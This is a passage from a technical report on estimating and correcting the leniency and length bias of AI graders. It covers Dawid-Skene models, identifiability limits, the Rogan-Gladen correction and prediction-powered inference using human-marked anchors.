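Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on 800 questions about whether one text follows from another, which 164 crowd workers had answered. MACE got 93% right and majority vote got 90%. In its best version, MACE's estimates of each worker's trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.91 with the workers' real accuracy, compared with 0.78 for a simple measure of how often each worker agreed with the others.

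Raykar and colleagues wanted to train software to recognise cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy can establish whether a patient has cancer, so they had to rely on radiologists, who often disagreed. Their model trains a classifier while it estimates the radiologists' error rates. In each round, the classifier predicts the probability of cancer from features of the image, and the model combines that prediction with the radiologists' votes. It then retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities.

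A version for essays could use features such as length or vocabulary. But if all the graders overrate long essays, the classifier will learn to overrate them too, which will reinforce the graders' mistake.

### Error tables compared with severity scales

In the Rasch model, raising a grader's severity lowers its sensitivity and raises its specificity. If all good items had one quality level and all bad items had another, a grader one logit stricter than the one in the table above would have a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.80. Changing severity alone could not produce a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.50, which is worse than the one in the table at recognising both good and bad work. An error table can describe that grader easily, but a scale model needs an extra number for each grader, called discrimination, which measures how sharply the grader's scores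 respond to quality.

A scale model handles borderline essays better because it treats disagreement near the pass mark as normal. The Dawid-Skene model classes every essay as either good or bad, so when graders split over one that is nearly good enough, it has to count some of them as wrong.

Error tables also grow quickly with the number of categories. On a five-point scale, each grader's table has 25 cells. The table can capture unusual habits, such as never giving a 3, but it ignores the order of the scores. It treats confusing a 4 with a 5 as no more similar to confusing a 3 with a 4 than to confusing a 1 with a 5.

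*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared the two approaches on AI graders. Its scale model, also called AGORA, gives each grader a discrimination and a set of thresholds that show how lenient the grader is. For five graders on a five-point scale, the model has 25 numbers to estimate, while the graders' error tables have 125 cells. With 50 items, 86% of those cells had fewer than five observations, and 25% still did with 1,600 items.

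Five AI models graded news summaries, replies in conversations and translations, and Ahn measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings:

| Items graded | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| Summaries, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| Replies, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
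| Replies, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| Translations, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

Dawid-Skene did about as well as AGORA on the full set of summaries, but with only 50 summaries it lost most of its advantage over the plain average. Ahn also tried 30 random panels of five graders. With these panels and 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain average on all three kinds of work (0.501 against 0.510 on summaries, for example). AGORA scored 0.518 on the same summaries but tied with the plain average on translations.

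Most of these differences are small, and they concern only the ranking of items, which an offset doesn't affect. The experiment therefore supports using a scale model to rank work when there are few items, but it doesn't test whether either approach removes leniency.

### Accuracy on AI graders' verdicts

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested Dawid-Skene on verdicts from nine AI models across four tasks of 1,000 items each. Three tasks involved reasoning from short texts, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models judged which of two answers was better.

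| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same question, other sentences) | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene improved on majority vote in only one of the four tasks, by 0.8 points. The best single grader beat Dawid-Skene in all four, but identifying that grader requires reference labels.

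The model's probabilities could still be useful for choosing which verdicts a person should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how well different signals separate a panel's wrong verdicts from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the uncertainty from Dawid-Skene scored 0.673, while a measure of how evenly the votes were split scored 0.625. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the vote split scored higher, at 0.744 compared with 0.730 for Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene scored higher on four of the five benchmarks, but on some of them only slightly.

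### The assumption of independent errors

Kohli attributes the poor result on MNLI to correlated errors, which can make the algorithm's estimates of the graders' error rates inaccurate. Independence is the model's most important assumption for AI graders, because they often have similar training data and weaknesses. If their errors had been independent, the 14 graders in the Singapore study would almost never have all missed the same invalid items.

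Shared errors make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If the three graders in the worked example were copies of one model that always gave the same verdict, three passes would provide no more evidence than one. The probability that the item is good would be 0.70, but the Dawid-Skene formula would still give 0.93.

The estimated error rates are distorted more. Suppose two of the graders are identical copies and the third errs independently, all with a true sensitivity of 0.95 and a true specificity of 0.60. The model that fits the votes best treats the copies' shared verdict as the truth. It therefore assigns both copies perfect sensitivity and specificity, which hides their leniency. The third grader has the same true rates as the copies, but its estimated sensitivity is 0.79 and its estimated specificity is 0.56.

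Human graders violate the assumption too. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not true in general", since almost all radiologists will recognise an advanced cancer. Modelling each item's difficulty, as GLAD does, can account for this kind of agreement, but it does not help when graders share a mistaken idea of good work, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a calculation that assumes graders err independently can be wrong even when it uses each grader's exact error rates. In a constructed example with three graders, such a calculation gives one label a probability of 97% when the true probability is 4%. The paper's model adds a term for each pair of graders, which represents their tendency to vote alike or differently. CARE, by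 Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), instead models hidden influences that affect several graders at once, such as a preference for long answers.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their model on six AI graders, and used the reference labels only to measure accuracy:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
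| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Estimating error rates under the independence assumption improved on majority vote by one to three points, and modelling the dependence between graders added another seven or eight. The second model needs more data, though, because it has more parameters to estimate. The version in the table has separate pair terms for each true class, so with six graders it has 43 parameters instead of 13. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

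## What can scores alone never reveal about leniency?

Scores alone cannot reveal how much leniency a whole panel of graders shares. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. If a quantity is not identifiable, at least two values fit the data equally well, no matter how much of that data there is. Shared leniency is not identifiable from scores. A grader's preference for long answers is not identifiable either, unless something besides the scores separates it from the quality of those answers.

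### Leniency shared by a whole panel

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a score of *k* over the score just below it are *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ, where *θ* is the quality of the work and *α* is the severity of the rater. Now add the same constant *s* to the quality of every essay and to the severity of every rater:

(*θ* + *s*) − (*α* + *s*) − *δ* − *τ*ₖ = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ

The constant cancels, so every probability in the model stays the same.

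Suppose a trusted human has a severity of zero. Three AI graders with severities of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5 are then all lenient, and they mark essays with an average quality of 0. A second panel, with severities of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, is fair on average and marks better essays, with an average quality of 1. The statistical model predicts the same marks for both panels, so we could not tell from the marks which panel we have, however many essays the graders mark. We can still tell which graders are more lenient than others, because the graders are half a logit apart in both panels.

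The software needs a zero point for its scale. Linacre describes the usual convention in *Noncenter facet = 1*, a page of the Facets manual: give the judges, items and tasks an average of zero and measure the students from there. If the analyst leaves the averages of two of these facets free, the estimates become ambiguous. *10 scale constraints*, a tutorial on the Rasch model, compares this arbitrary zero to zero on the Celsius scale.

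The convention of setting the graders' average to zero can badly mislead people who read it as a finding. Sunkavalli's 12 graders scored the Brazilian essays about 88 points below the human reference on average. Without the human scores, a grader 88 points below the humans would seem perfectly fair, and Llama 3.3 70B, which was 30 points above them, would seem 118 points too generous.

Scale compression can go undetected in the same way. Some models multiply the gap between quality and severity by each grader's discrimination, which is how sharply the grader responds to differences in quality. Doubling every quality, severity and threshold while halving every discrimination leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same scores could therefore come from graders that respond sharply to small differences in quality or weakly to large ones.

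Estimating relative leniency is still useful. *GIM* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language models, estimated the leniency of five AI graders together with the difficulty of the questions. The graders differed by up to 1.10 logits. When one grader had calibrated the questions and another scored the models, the models' estimated abilities were off by up to 0.36 logits. Subtracting the estimated leniencies reduced the error to 0.06 or less. This correction makes the five graders interchangeable, but it doesn't show whether all five are too lenient, and the leniency of any new grader would be unknown.

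An analyst can give the zero a meaning by anchoring it to human ratings, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for social media comments. They needed that link to conclude that all nine of their AI models were less severe than the median human.

### Recovering error rates from pass-or-fail votes

The Dawid-Skene model can measure the leniency of an entire panel without an answer key if its assumptions hold. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) sets out the conditions for two classes, such as good and bad.

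The number of graders determines whether their votes provide enough independent numbers to estimate the unknowns in the statistical model. One grader provides only its pass rate, but the model has three unknowns: the grader's sensitivity, its specificity and the share of good items. Two graders can produce four combinations of votes. The frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three graders provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

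The three lenient graders from the previous section's example, each with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, show how the calculation works. Half of the items are good, but the analyst sees only the votes:

1. Each grader passes 67.5% of the items. Any two of them both pass 53.1%, whereas unrelated votes would give 45.6%. The excess, or covariance, is 0.0756.
2. In the model, the covariance equals one grader's Youden's J times the other's, times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of good items.
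3. The average product of all three graders' deviations from their own pass rates is proportional to 1 − 2*p*. Here it is zero, so *p* is 0.5.
4. J squared is therefore 0.0756 / 0.25, and J is 0.55.
5. The pass rate equals the share of bad items that a grader passes plus J times *p*. That share is 0.675 − 0.275, or 0.40, which gives the true specificity of 0.60. The sensitivity is 0.40 + 0.55, or 0.95.

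This requires that errors are independent, error rates are constant within each class, both classes occur, and at least three graders have a nonzero J.

Even then, the solution with the labels swapped remains. Here it gives each grader a sensitivity of 0.40, a specificity of 0.05 and a J of −0.55. Assuming that one particular grader does better than chance is enough to rule it out. Ba and colleagues instead choose the solution that agrees better with the majority vote, which would be wrong if most of the panel did worse than chance.

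Two graders can be enough if the items come in two groups with different shares of good work, such as essays from first-year and final-year students. Each group gives three numbers, making six in total, and there are six unknowns: two error rates for each grader and the share of good work in each group. Hui and Walter published this design for medical tests in 1980. It requires each grader to have the same error rates in both groups, so it would fail if a grader were more lenient with first-year students.

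The result for three graders extends to longer scales. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), by Allman, Matias and Rhodes, uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three independent observations of each item generally determine the classes and error rates, but not which label belongs to which class. Five classes can be labeled in 120 ways, and to choose among them an analyst has to assume more about the graders than that they do better than chance.

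Estimates of this kind can be useful even when nobody has verified the assumptions. Hanada and Futami tried their method on photographs that three people had each labeled as showing an animal or a vehicle. They estimated the people's error rates from the labels alone, then used those rates to adjust a classifier's probabilities. This moved the probabilities closer to the reference answers, while adjusting them to the raw labels instead moved them further away.

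### Errors that all the graders share

The Dawid-Skene model finds two groups of items that graders treat differently. Those groups need not match the human standard of good and bad.

In a hypothetical set of 900 essays, 300 are strong, 300 are mediocre and 300 are weak, and a teacher would pass only the strong ones. Three AI graders each pass 95% of the strong essays, 95% of the mediocre ones and 10% of the weak ones, voting independently within each kind of essay. A statistical model that divides the essays into two groups, good and bad, fits these votes perfectly. It estimates that 67% of the essays are good and that each grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. By the teacher's standard, only 33% are good and the specificity is 0.475, because the graders pass nearly all the mediocre essays. Adding more graders with the same pass rates would make the model's estimates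 more precise without correcting them.

The graders in this example violate the independence assumption once we use the teacher's classes. If one grader fails an essay that the teacher would also fail, the essay is probably weak, and the others will probably fail it too. Medical statisticians know this problem well from tests that measure the same biological marker. Ignoring the dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the share of people with the disease, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*.

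Dependence between graders is hard to model when there are few of them. Three graders give seven independent numbers, and the model already has seven unknowns before a term for dependence between two graders adds an eighth. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) reports that, for veterinary tests, the data no longer gave a unique estimate once such terms were added. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) examines priors that pull these terms towards zero, which replaces some of the missing information with an assumption. Six graders give 63 independent numbers, more than the 43 parameters in Balasubramanian and colleagues' model. But no number of pair terms can reveal an error that every grader makes in the same way, as with the mediocre essays above.

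AI graders share many errors. On one reasoning task, Kohli found that all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Using different models does not reliably solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), shared errors remained when the researchers varied the model family, prompt style and training seed.

Statistical adjustment can make verdicts much less accurate. Zhao and colleagues used Dawid-Skene to combine small open-weight models' verdicts on which of two answers people had judged better. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for majority vote. The results were almost the same when the models judged which answer was safer. On toxic comments, though, Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by 73.5% to 69.1%. Without an answer key, the analyst could not have known whether Dawid-Skene would do better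 or worse than majority vote.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) treats agreement among its four AI graders only as a sign of reliability. To test whether the graders were right, the researchers asked three people to annotate 50 of the items without seeing the graders' verdicts.

### The split between quality and length

When a grader only picks the better of two answers, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its choice, but a preference for long answers can change it. A natural remedy is to estimate that preference and subtract it. However, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) showed that the preference can't be estimated from comparisons alone.

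Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. When a grader sees answer A first and answer B second, the log-odds that it prefers A are

*θ*ᴬ − *θ*ᴮ + *g*(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) + *κ*

where *θ* is quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, *g* is the grader's preference for length and *κ* is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now raise the quality of every long answer by *d* and lower the length preference by *d*:

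(*θ*ᴬ + *dx*ᴬ) − (*θ*ᴮ + *dx*ᴮ) + (*g* − *d*)(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) + *κ* = *θ*ᴬ − *θ*ᴮ + *g*(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) + *κ*

A grader that unfairly favours long answers makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a fair grader faced with long answers that really are better. The comparisons determine only the sum of real quality and bias, *θ* + *gx*, which we can call apparent quality. As Xu and colleagues point out, econometricians and psychometricians have long known that the effect of an item's fixed feature cannot be estimated separately when every item already has its own free parameter.

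Software still produces an estimate of *g*, because a Bayesian analysis breaks the tie with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Xu and colleagues' priors favour values near zero for both quality and *g*. Writing *φ* for apparent quality, they show that the result is

*g* = *λN* Cov(*φ*, *x*) / (*λN* Var(*x*) + 1/*τ*²)

where *N* is the number of answers, *λ* is the strength of the prior on quality and *τ* is the width of the prior on *g*. Their usual settings were 30 answers, *λ* = 1 and 1/*τ*² = 0.1. Suppose half of the answers are long and their apparent quality is 1.0 higher on average. The formula then attributes 0.99 of that gap to bias. With a much narrower prior, 1/*τ*² = 10, it would attribute only 0.43 to bias, and the comparisons would give no reason to prefer either figure. With the usual settings, the analyst has in effect assumed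 that long answers are no better than short ones on average.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on real comparisons by four open-weight models. They fixed *g* at a series of values, re-estimated everything else each time, and recorded how much the fit changed. They measured fit as the natural logarithm of the probability the statistical model gives the data, in units called nats. The change was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools of answers. The largest pools had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but contained no more information about *g*.

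### When the assumption helps and when it harms

The correction can still improve a ranking if long answers are no better than short ones. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark where this was true. Each answer consisted of six statements about the Moon, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half the answers, every statement came with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. Each pool had 30 answers, five of them entirely correct. The researchers measured top-*k* recall, here the share of those five that appeared in the grader's top five.

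For five cheap graders, the correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, from 0.50 to 0.82, and GPT-4o-mini went from 0.56 to 0.76. The gains were statistically significant for the two graders with ten pools each, while the other three had too few pools for a meaningful test. Seven stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found all five correct answers without correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred short answers, and the correction lowered its recall from 0.93 to 0.87.

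A simpler method, which removes the part of each score that length predicts, did as well as the full model, with an average recall of 0.85 on the five biased graders. It relies on the same assumption.

The correction can do harm when better answers also tend to be longer, because it then subtracts points earned for real quality. In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and became a loss at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60. That point depended mainly on the number of answers and the strength of the bias, since a stronger bias gives the correction more to fix. These figures are not thresholds for other tasks, and nobody can calculate the correlation for a new task without trusted quality scores.

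The correction also reduced recall on two real datasets. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated, longer summaries tended to be better, and recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

### Adding the missing information

One solution is to show the grader the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions have the same quality *θ*, so it cancels when the grader compares them, and the log-odds of choosing the long version when it comes first are *g* + *κ*. Xu and colleagues built pools this way and analysed the comparisons twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with the same quality for both. The table shows how much the fit changed as *g* moved up to one unit above or below its estimate.

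| Different contents, each in two versions | Comparisons per pool | Separate qualities (nats) | Shared quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

When the two versions of an answer share the same quality, the data strongly favour some values of *g* over others, and more comparisons improve the estimate. But the analyst has to be sure that the extra text adds nothing of value. If a teacher would give credit for the elaboration, the two versions differ in quality and the design would count that credit as bias. The result also depends on the kind of text added. GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with elaborate clauses to a plain one with the same content, but it penalised obvious padding.

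Swapping the order of the answers identifies position bias in much the same way. If the grader judges A against B in both orders, the log-odds of choosing the first answer add up to 2*κ*, because the quality and length terms cancel. DeepSeek-chat had an estimated *κ* of −2.40, so with two equally good answers of the same length it would choose the first only about 8% of the time. Swapping doesn't identify length bias, because the same answer is longer in both orders. For the five biased graders, taking a majority vote over both orders left recall unchanged at 0.61.

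Human labels can separate quality from length when nobody can rewrite the work. Xu and colleagues used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with a human verdict on each. In some pairs, the worse answer looks attractive. In one subset of these, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while the human verdict went to the longer answer in only 13%. A correction fitted to the human verdicts raised the grader's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where the grader's preference for length matched the human one, agreement barely changed.

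With only a few labels, it is easier to test whether a correction helps than to estimate how large it should be. Xu and colleagues propose collecting some trusted comparisons, or anchors, and applying the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. They tested this rule on 60 pools from five graders, drawing 100 sets of anchors for each pool. The rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 decisions with five anchors and in none with ten or more, although 60 pools are too few to rule out an error in up to 6% of pools.

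The rule is conservative. Where the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten anchors and 59% with 40. In those pools, average recall with 40 anchors was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for always applying the correction. The anchors can come from people or a stronger model, but using a model makes its preferences the standard. A new kind of task also needs a new test, because length may be a sign of quality there.

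### Methods that need no human labels

Some methods are designed to remove bias without labels. These methods either have a weaker goal than accuracy or rely on an assumption about the graders that we would otherwise need labels to establish.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, aim only to limit how much irrelevant features, such as an answer's formatting, affect a grader's scores. They measure how much the scores move when these features change, then shrink the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that such changes will rarely move the final scores by more than a chosen amount. On a benchmark of 500 difficult questions, the adjusted scores of four graders had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original ones.

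The guarantee concerns stability, and Feuer and colleagues say they make no claim about absolute accuracy. A grader that gave every answer three marks too many, however the answer was formatted, would pass the sensitivity test and remain just as lenient. Shrinking the scores also narrows their range. The guarantee covers unmeasured biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the measured ones.

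*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the consensus of a panel in place of human labels. Ten language models compared pairs of one another's answers, and each grader's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. A small neural network adjusts how much each comparison changes the ratings. Its inputs describe the two answers and how closely each resembles the grader's own answer to the same question, which helps detect a grader that favours its own style. The researchers trained the network to bring every grader's ratings closer to the panel average.

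On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between graders by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the panel's plain average, which needs no neural network, had a correlation of 0.89, so UDA is more useful for improving a single grader than for replacing a panel.

UDA assumes that the graders' biases differ enough to cancel out in the average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most graders prefer long answers, UDA may reinforce that preference. They also found that graders can agree more while becoming less accurate. When they removed the inputs about the grader's own answer, the spread between graders fell slightly further, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below its starting value.

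CARE, Zhao and colleagues' model of hidden influences, separates the graders' scores into several hidden factors. One of these should be quality, but the scores do not show which one. The version for continuous scores assumes that it is the factor behind the most shared variation. This rule often works. Across six scoring tasks, that version had a lower average error than majority vote, the plain average and two other statistical methods. On a set of peer reviews, one of the remaining factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so it may well reflect a bias. But if all the graders responded more strongly to length than to quality, the rule would identify the length factor as quality. Where the rule may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor.

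## How does a human-marked sample correct an AI grader's average, and how large must it be?

The human marks in an anchor set provide information about shared leniency that AI scores alone lack. A few hundred anchors are often enough to correct an average. But if the grader is weak, the correction can be so imprecise that averaging the human marks and ignoring the AI would be better.

### Correcting a pass rate

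The items that a grader passes include good ones that it passed correctly and bad ones that it passed by mistake. Let *t* be the true share of good items, *Se* the grader's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The raw pass rate, *r*, is then

*r* = *t* × *Se* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *Sp*) = (1 − *Sp*) + *J* × *t*

where *J* is Youden's J, or *Se* + *Sp* − 1. Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* + *Sp* − 1) / *J*

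This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of a large batch. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55, or 72.7%. In a batch of 1,000, that means 727 good items and 273 bad ones. The grader passes 691 of the good items and 109 of the bad ones, for a total of 800. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which 109 of the passes are mistakes.

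A lenient grader's raw rate can be too low. If every item were good, this grader would still fail 5% of them. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is (1 − *Sp*) / (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which is 89% here. The raw rate overstates quality when the true rate is below 89% and understates it when the true rate is above 89%. In Lee and colleagues' main example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the mistakes cancel out at a true rate of 75%.

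The same method works for a scale with several categories if the analyst replaces the two rates with a full error table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers with recommendations from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a grader that favoured the middle of the scale. There were 250 true "weak accept" papers, but the grader's raw count averaged 312. A correction based on 200 anchors lowered that average to 265. The corrected counts varied more between simulations than the raw ones, because a six-category table has many more error rates to estimate.

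### How many anchors the correction needs

In practice the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With *n* items that only the AI has marked, *G* good anchors and *B* bad anchors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*B* + *t*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*G*] / *J*²

The first term comes from the limited number of AI-marked items, the second from uncertainty about specificity, and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. The AI can mark many items at low cost, so the first term can be close to zero, but the other two shrink only when people mark more anchors.

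For the grader above, with 100 good and 100 bad anchors and a very large batch, the variance is (0.000179 + 0.000251) / 0.3025, or 0.00142. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval is 72.7% plus or minus about 7 points, or roughly 65% to 80%. The uncorrected rate is at the upper edge of this interval.

Because of the division by *J*², correcting a weak grader takes many more anchors. If *J* is halved and nothing else changes, the margin of error doubles, and undoing that takes four times as many anchors. The typical grader in the Singapore study of programming feedback had a *J* of 0.21. With the same true rate and the same 200 anchors, its margin would be 17 points, and getting back to 7 points would take about 1,100 anchors.

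Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 anchors are enough for an interval shorter than 10 percentage points. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 30% of the items. This is an unusually easy case. A grader with that specificity would pass 30% of the items even if all were bad, so the corrected rate is exactly zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, the paper's formula gives a length of about 13 points for 200 evenly split anchors. If the same grader passed 50% of the items, the interval would be 21 points long, and shortening it to 10 points would take almost 900 anchors.

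The division between good and bad anchors also matters. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate grader, the interval is shortest when

*B* / *G* ≈ (1/*r* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*) / (1 − *Se*)]

More of the anchors should therefore be bad work when the grader passes few items or makes most of its mistakes on bad work. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest marking a pilot set first, for example ten anchors of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest. For their grader with a raw rate of 50%, the formula gives 127 bad anchors and 73 good ones, which reduces the margin from 10.5 points to 9.6. In the first example, with the 80% raw rate, an even split is close to the best.

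Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the comparisons as anchors. For six language models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits. The intervals were wide, with average lengths between 0.18 and 0.27.

Human marks alone can give a smaller margin than the Rogan-Gladen correction. If people mark 200 randomly chosen items and 72.7% are good, the ordinary 95% margin is 6.2 points, compared with 7.4 points for the correction. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human marking with the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At that level, the correction only matches human marking, and only when half of the items are good. At 95%, the correction does better when the true rate is between about 6%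 and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction does badly in that comparison because it uses the anchors only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the anchors are a random sample of the items, the share of them that humans passed is also direct evidence about the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that evidence. Its estimate is

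AI average on all the items + average of (human score − AI score) on the anchors

The second term is the grader's severity, defined at the start of this report, so PPI adds the estimated severity to the AI's average. If the grader passes 80% of all items, and on the anchors it passes 80% while humans pass 72.7%, the estimated severity is −7.3 points and the corrected pass rate is 80 − 7.3, or 72.7%.

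Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, PPI works on essay marks without any change. Its precision depends on how much the grader's error varies from essay to essay. In Sunkavalli's audit, the typical error on a Brazilian essay was still about 160 points out of 1,000 after subtracting the grader's offset. With errors of that size, 100 anchors would give the average a margin of about 31 points, and a margin of 10 points would require almost 1,000.

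PPI can still be worse than human marking alone if the grader is poor, because it adds the grader's noise to the estimate. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by deciding how much weight to give the AI:

human average on the anchors + *λ* × (AI average on all the items − AI average on the anchors)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting *λ* = 0 gives the human average on the anchors alone. Suppose humans pass 76% of the anchors, and the AI passes 84% of the anchors but only 80% of all items, so the anchors were probably a little better than the rest. PPI subtracts the full 4-point difference from the human 76% and gives 72%. For the grader in our example, the best *λ* is about 0.68, so PPI++ subtracts 2.7 points and gives 73.3%.

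The table shows the 95% margins from the variance formulas, assuming a true rate of 72.7%, 200 randomly chosen anchors and unlimited AI-marked items.

| Method | Grader with *J* = 0.55 | Grader with *J* = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks on the anchors only | ±6.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.0 points | ±18.6 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±5.9 points |

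Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples if the anchors are a random sample of the target items and the grader is imperfect but better than chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they showed that no standard method can have a lower large-sample variance than PPI++ with the best *λ*. For ratings on a scale, an analyst can sometimes get a lower variance by estimating the average human score separately for each AI rating, because the relation between human and AI scores may not be a straight line.

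The difference is largest for weak graders. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. As *J* approaches zero, PPI++ gives the AI's scores less weight and its estimate moves toward the human average, while Rogan-Gladen divides by a number close to zero.

Chen and colleagues also tested these methods on three pairs of chatbots, each with 414 to 494 human votes, and used a tenth of the votes as anchors. The graders were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, and an interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. The usual formula for 41 to 49 human votes alone gives a width of about 0.25, so even PPI++ showed no visible gain from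 using these graders.

The raw AI win rates were worse because their intervals were narrow and often missed the true rate. For both graders on one pair, and for GPT-4o-mini on another, the interval did not contain the true rate in any of 1,000 random splits.

### Anchors from a different population

PPI's advantage depends on the anchors being a random sample of the target items. Suppose the anchors are 100 good and 100 bad items, as in the first calculation. Humans pass 50% of them and the grader passes 67.5%, so the average difference is −17.5 points. PPI would lower the raw rate of 80% to 62.5%, which is ten points too low. Rogan-Gladen would still give 72.7%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of good and bad anchors.

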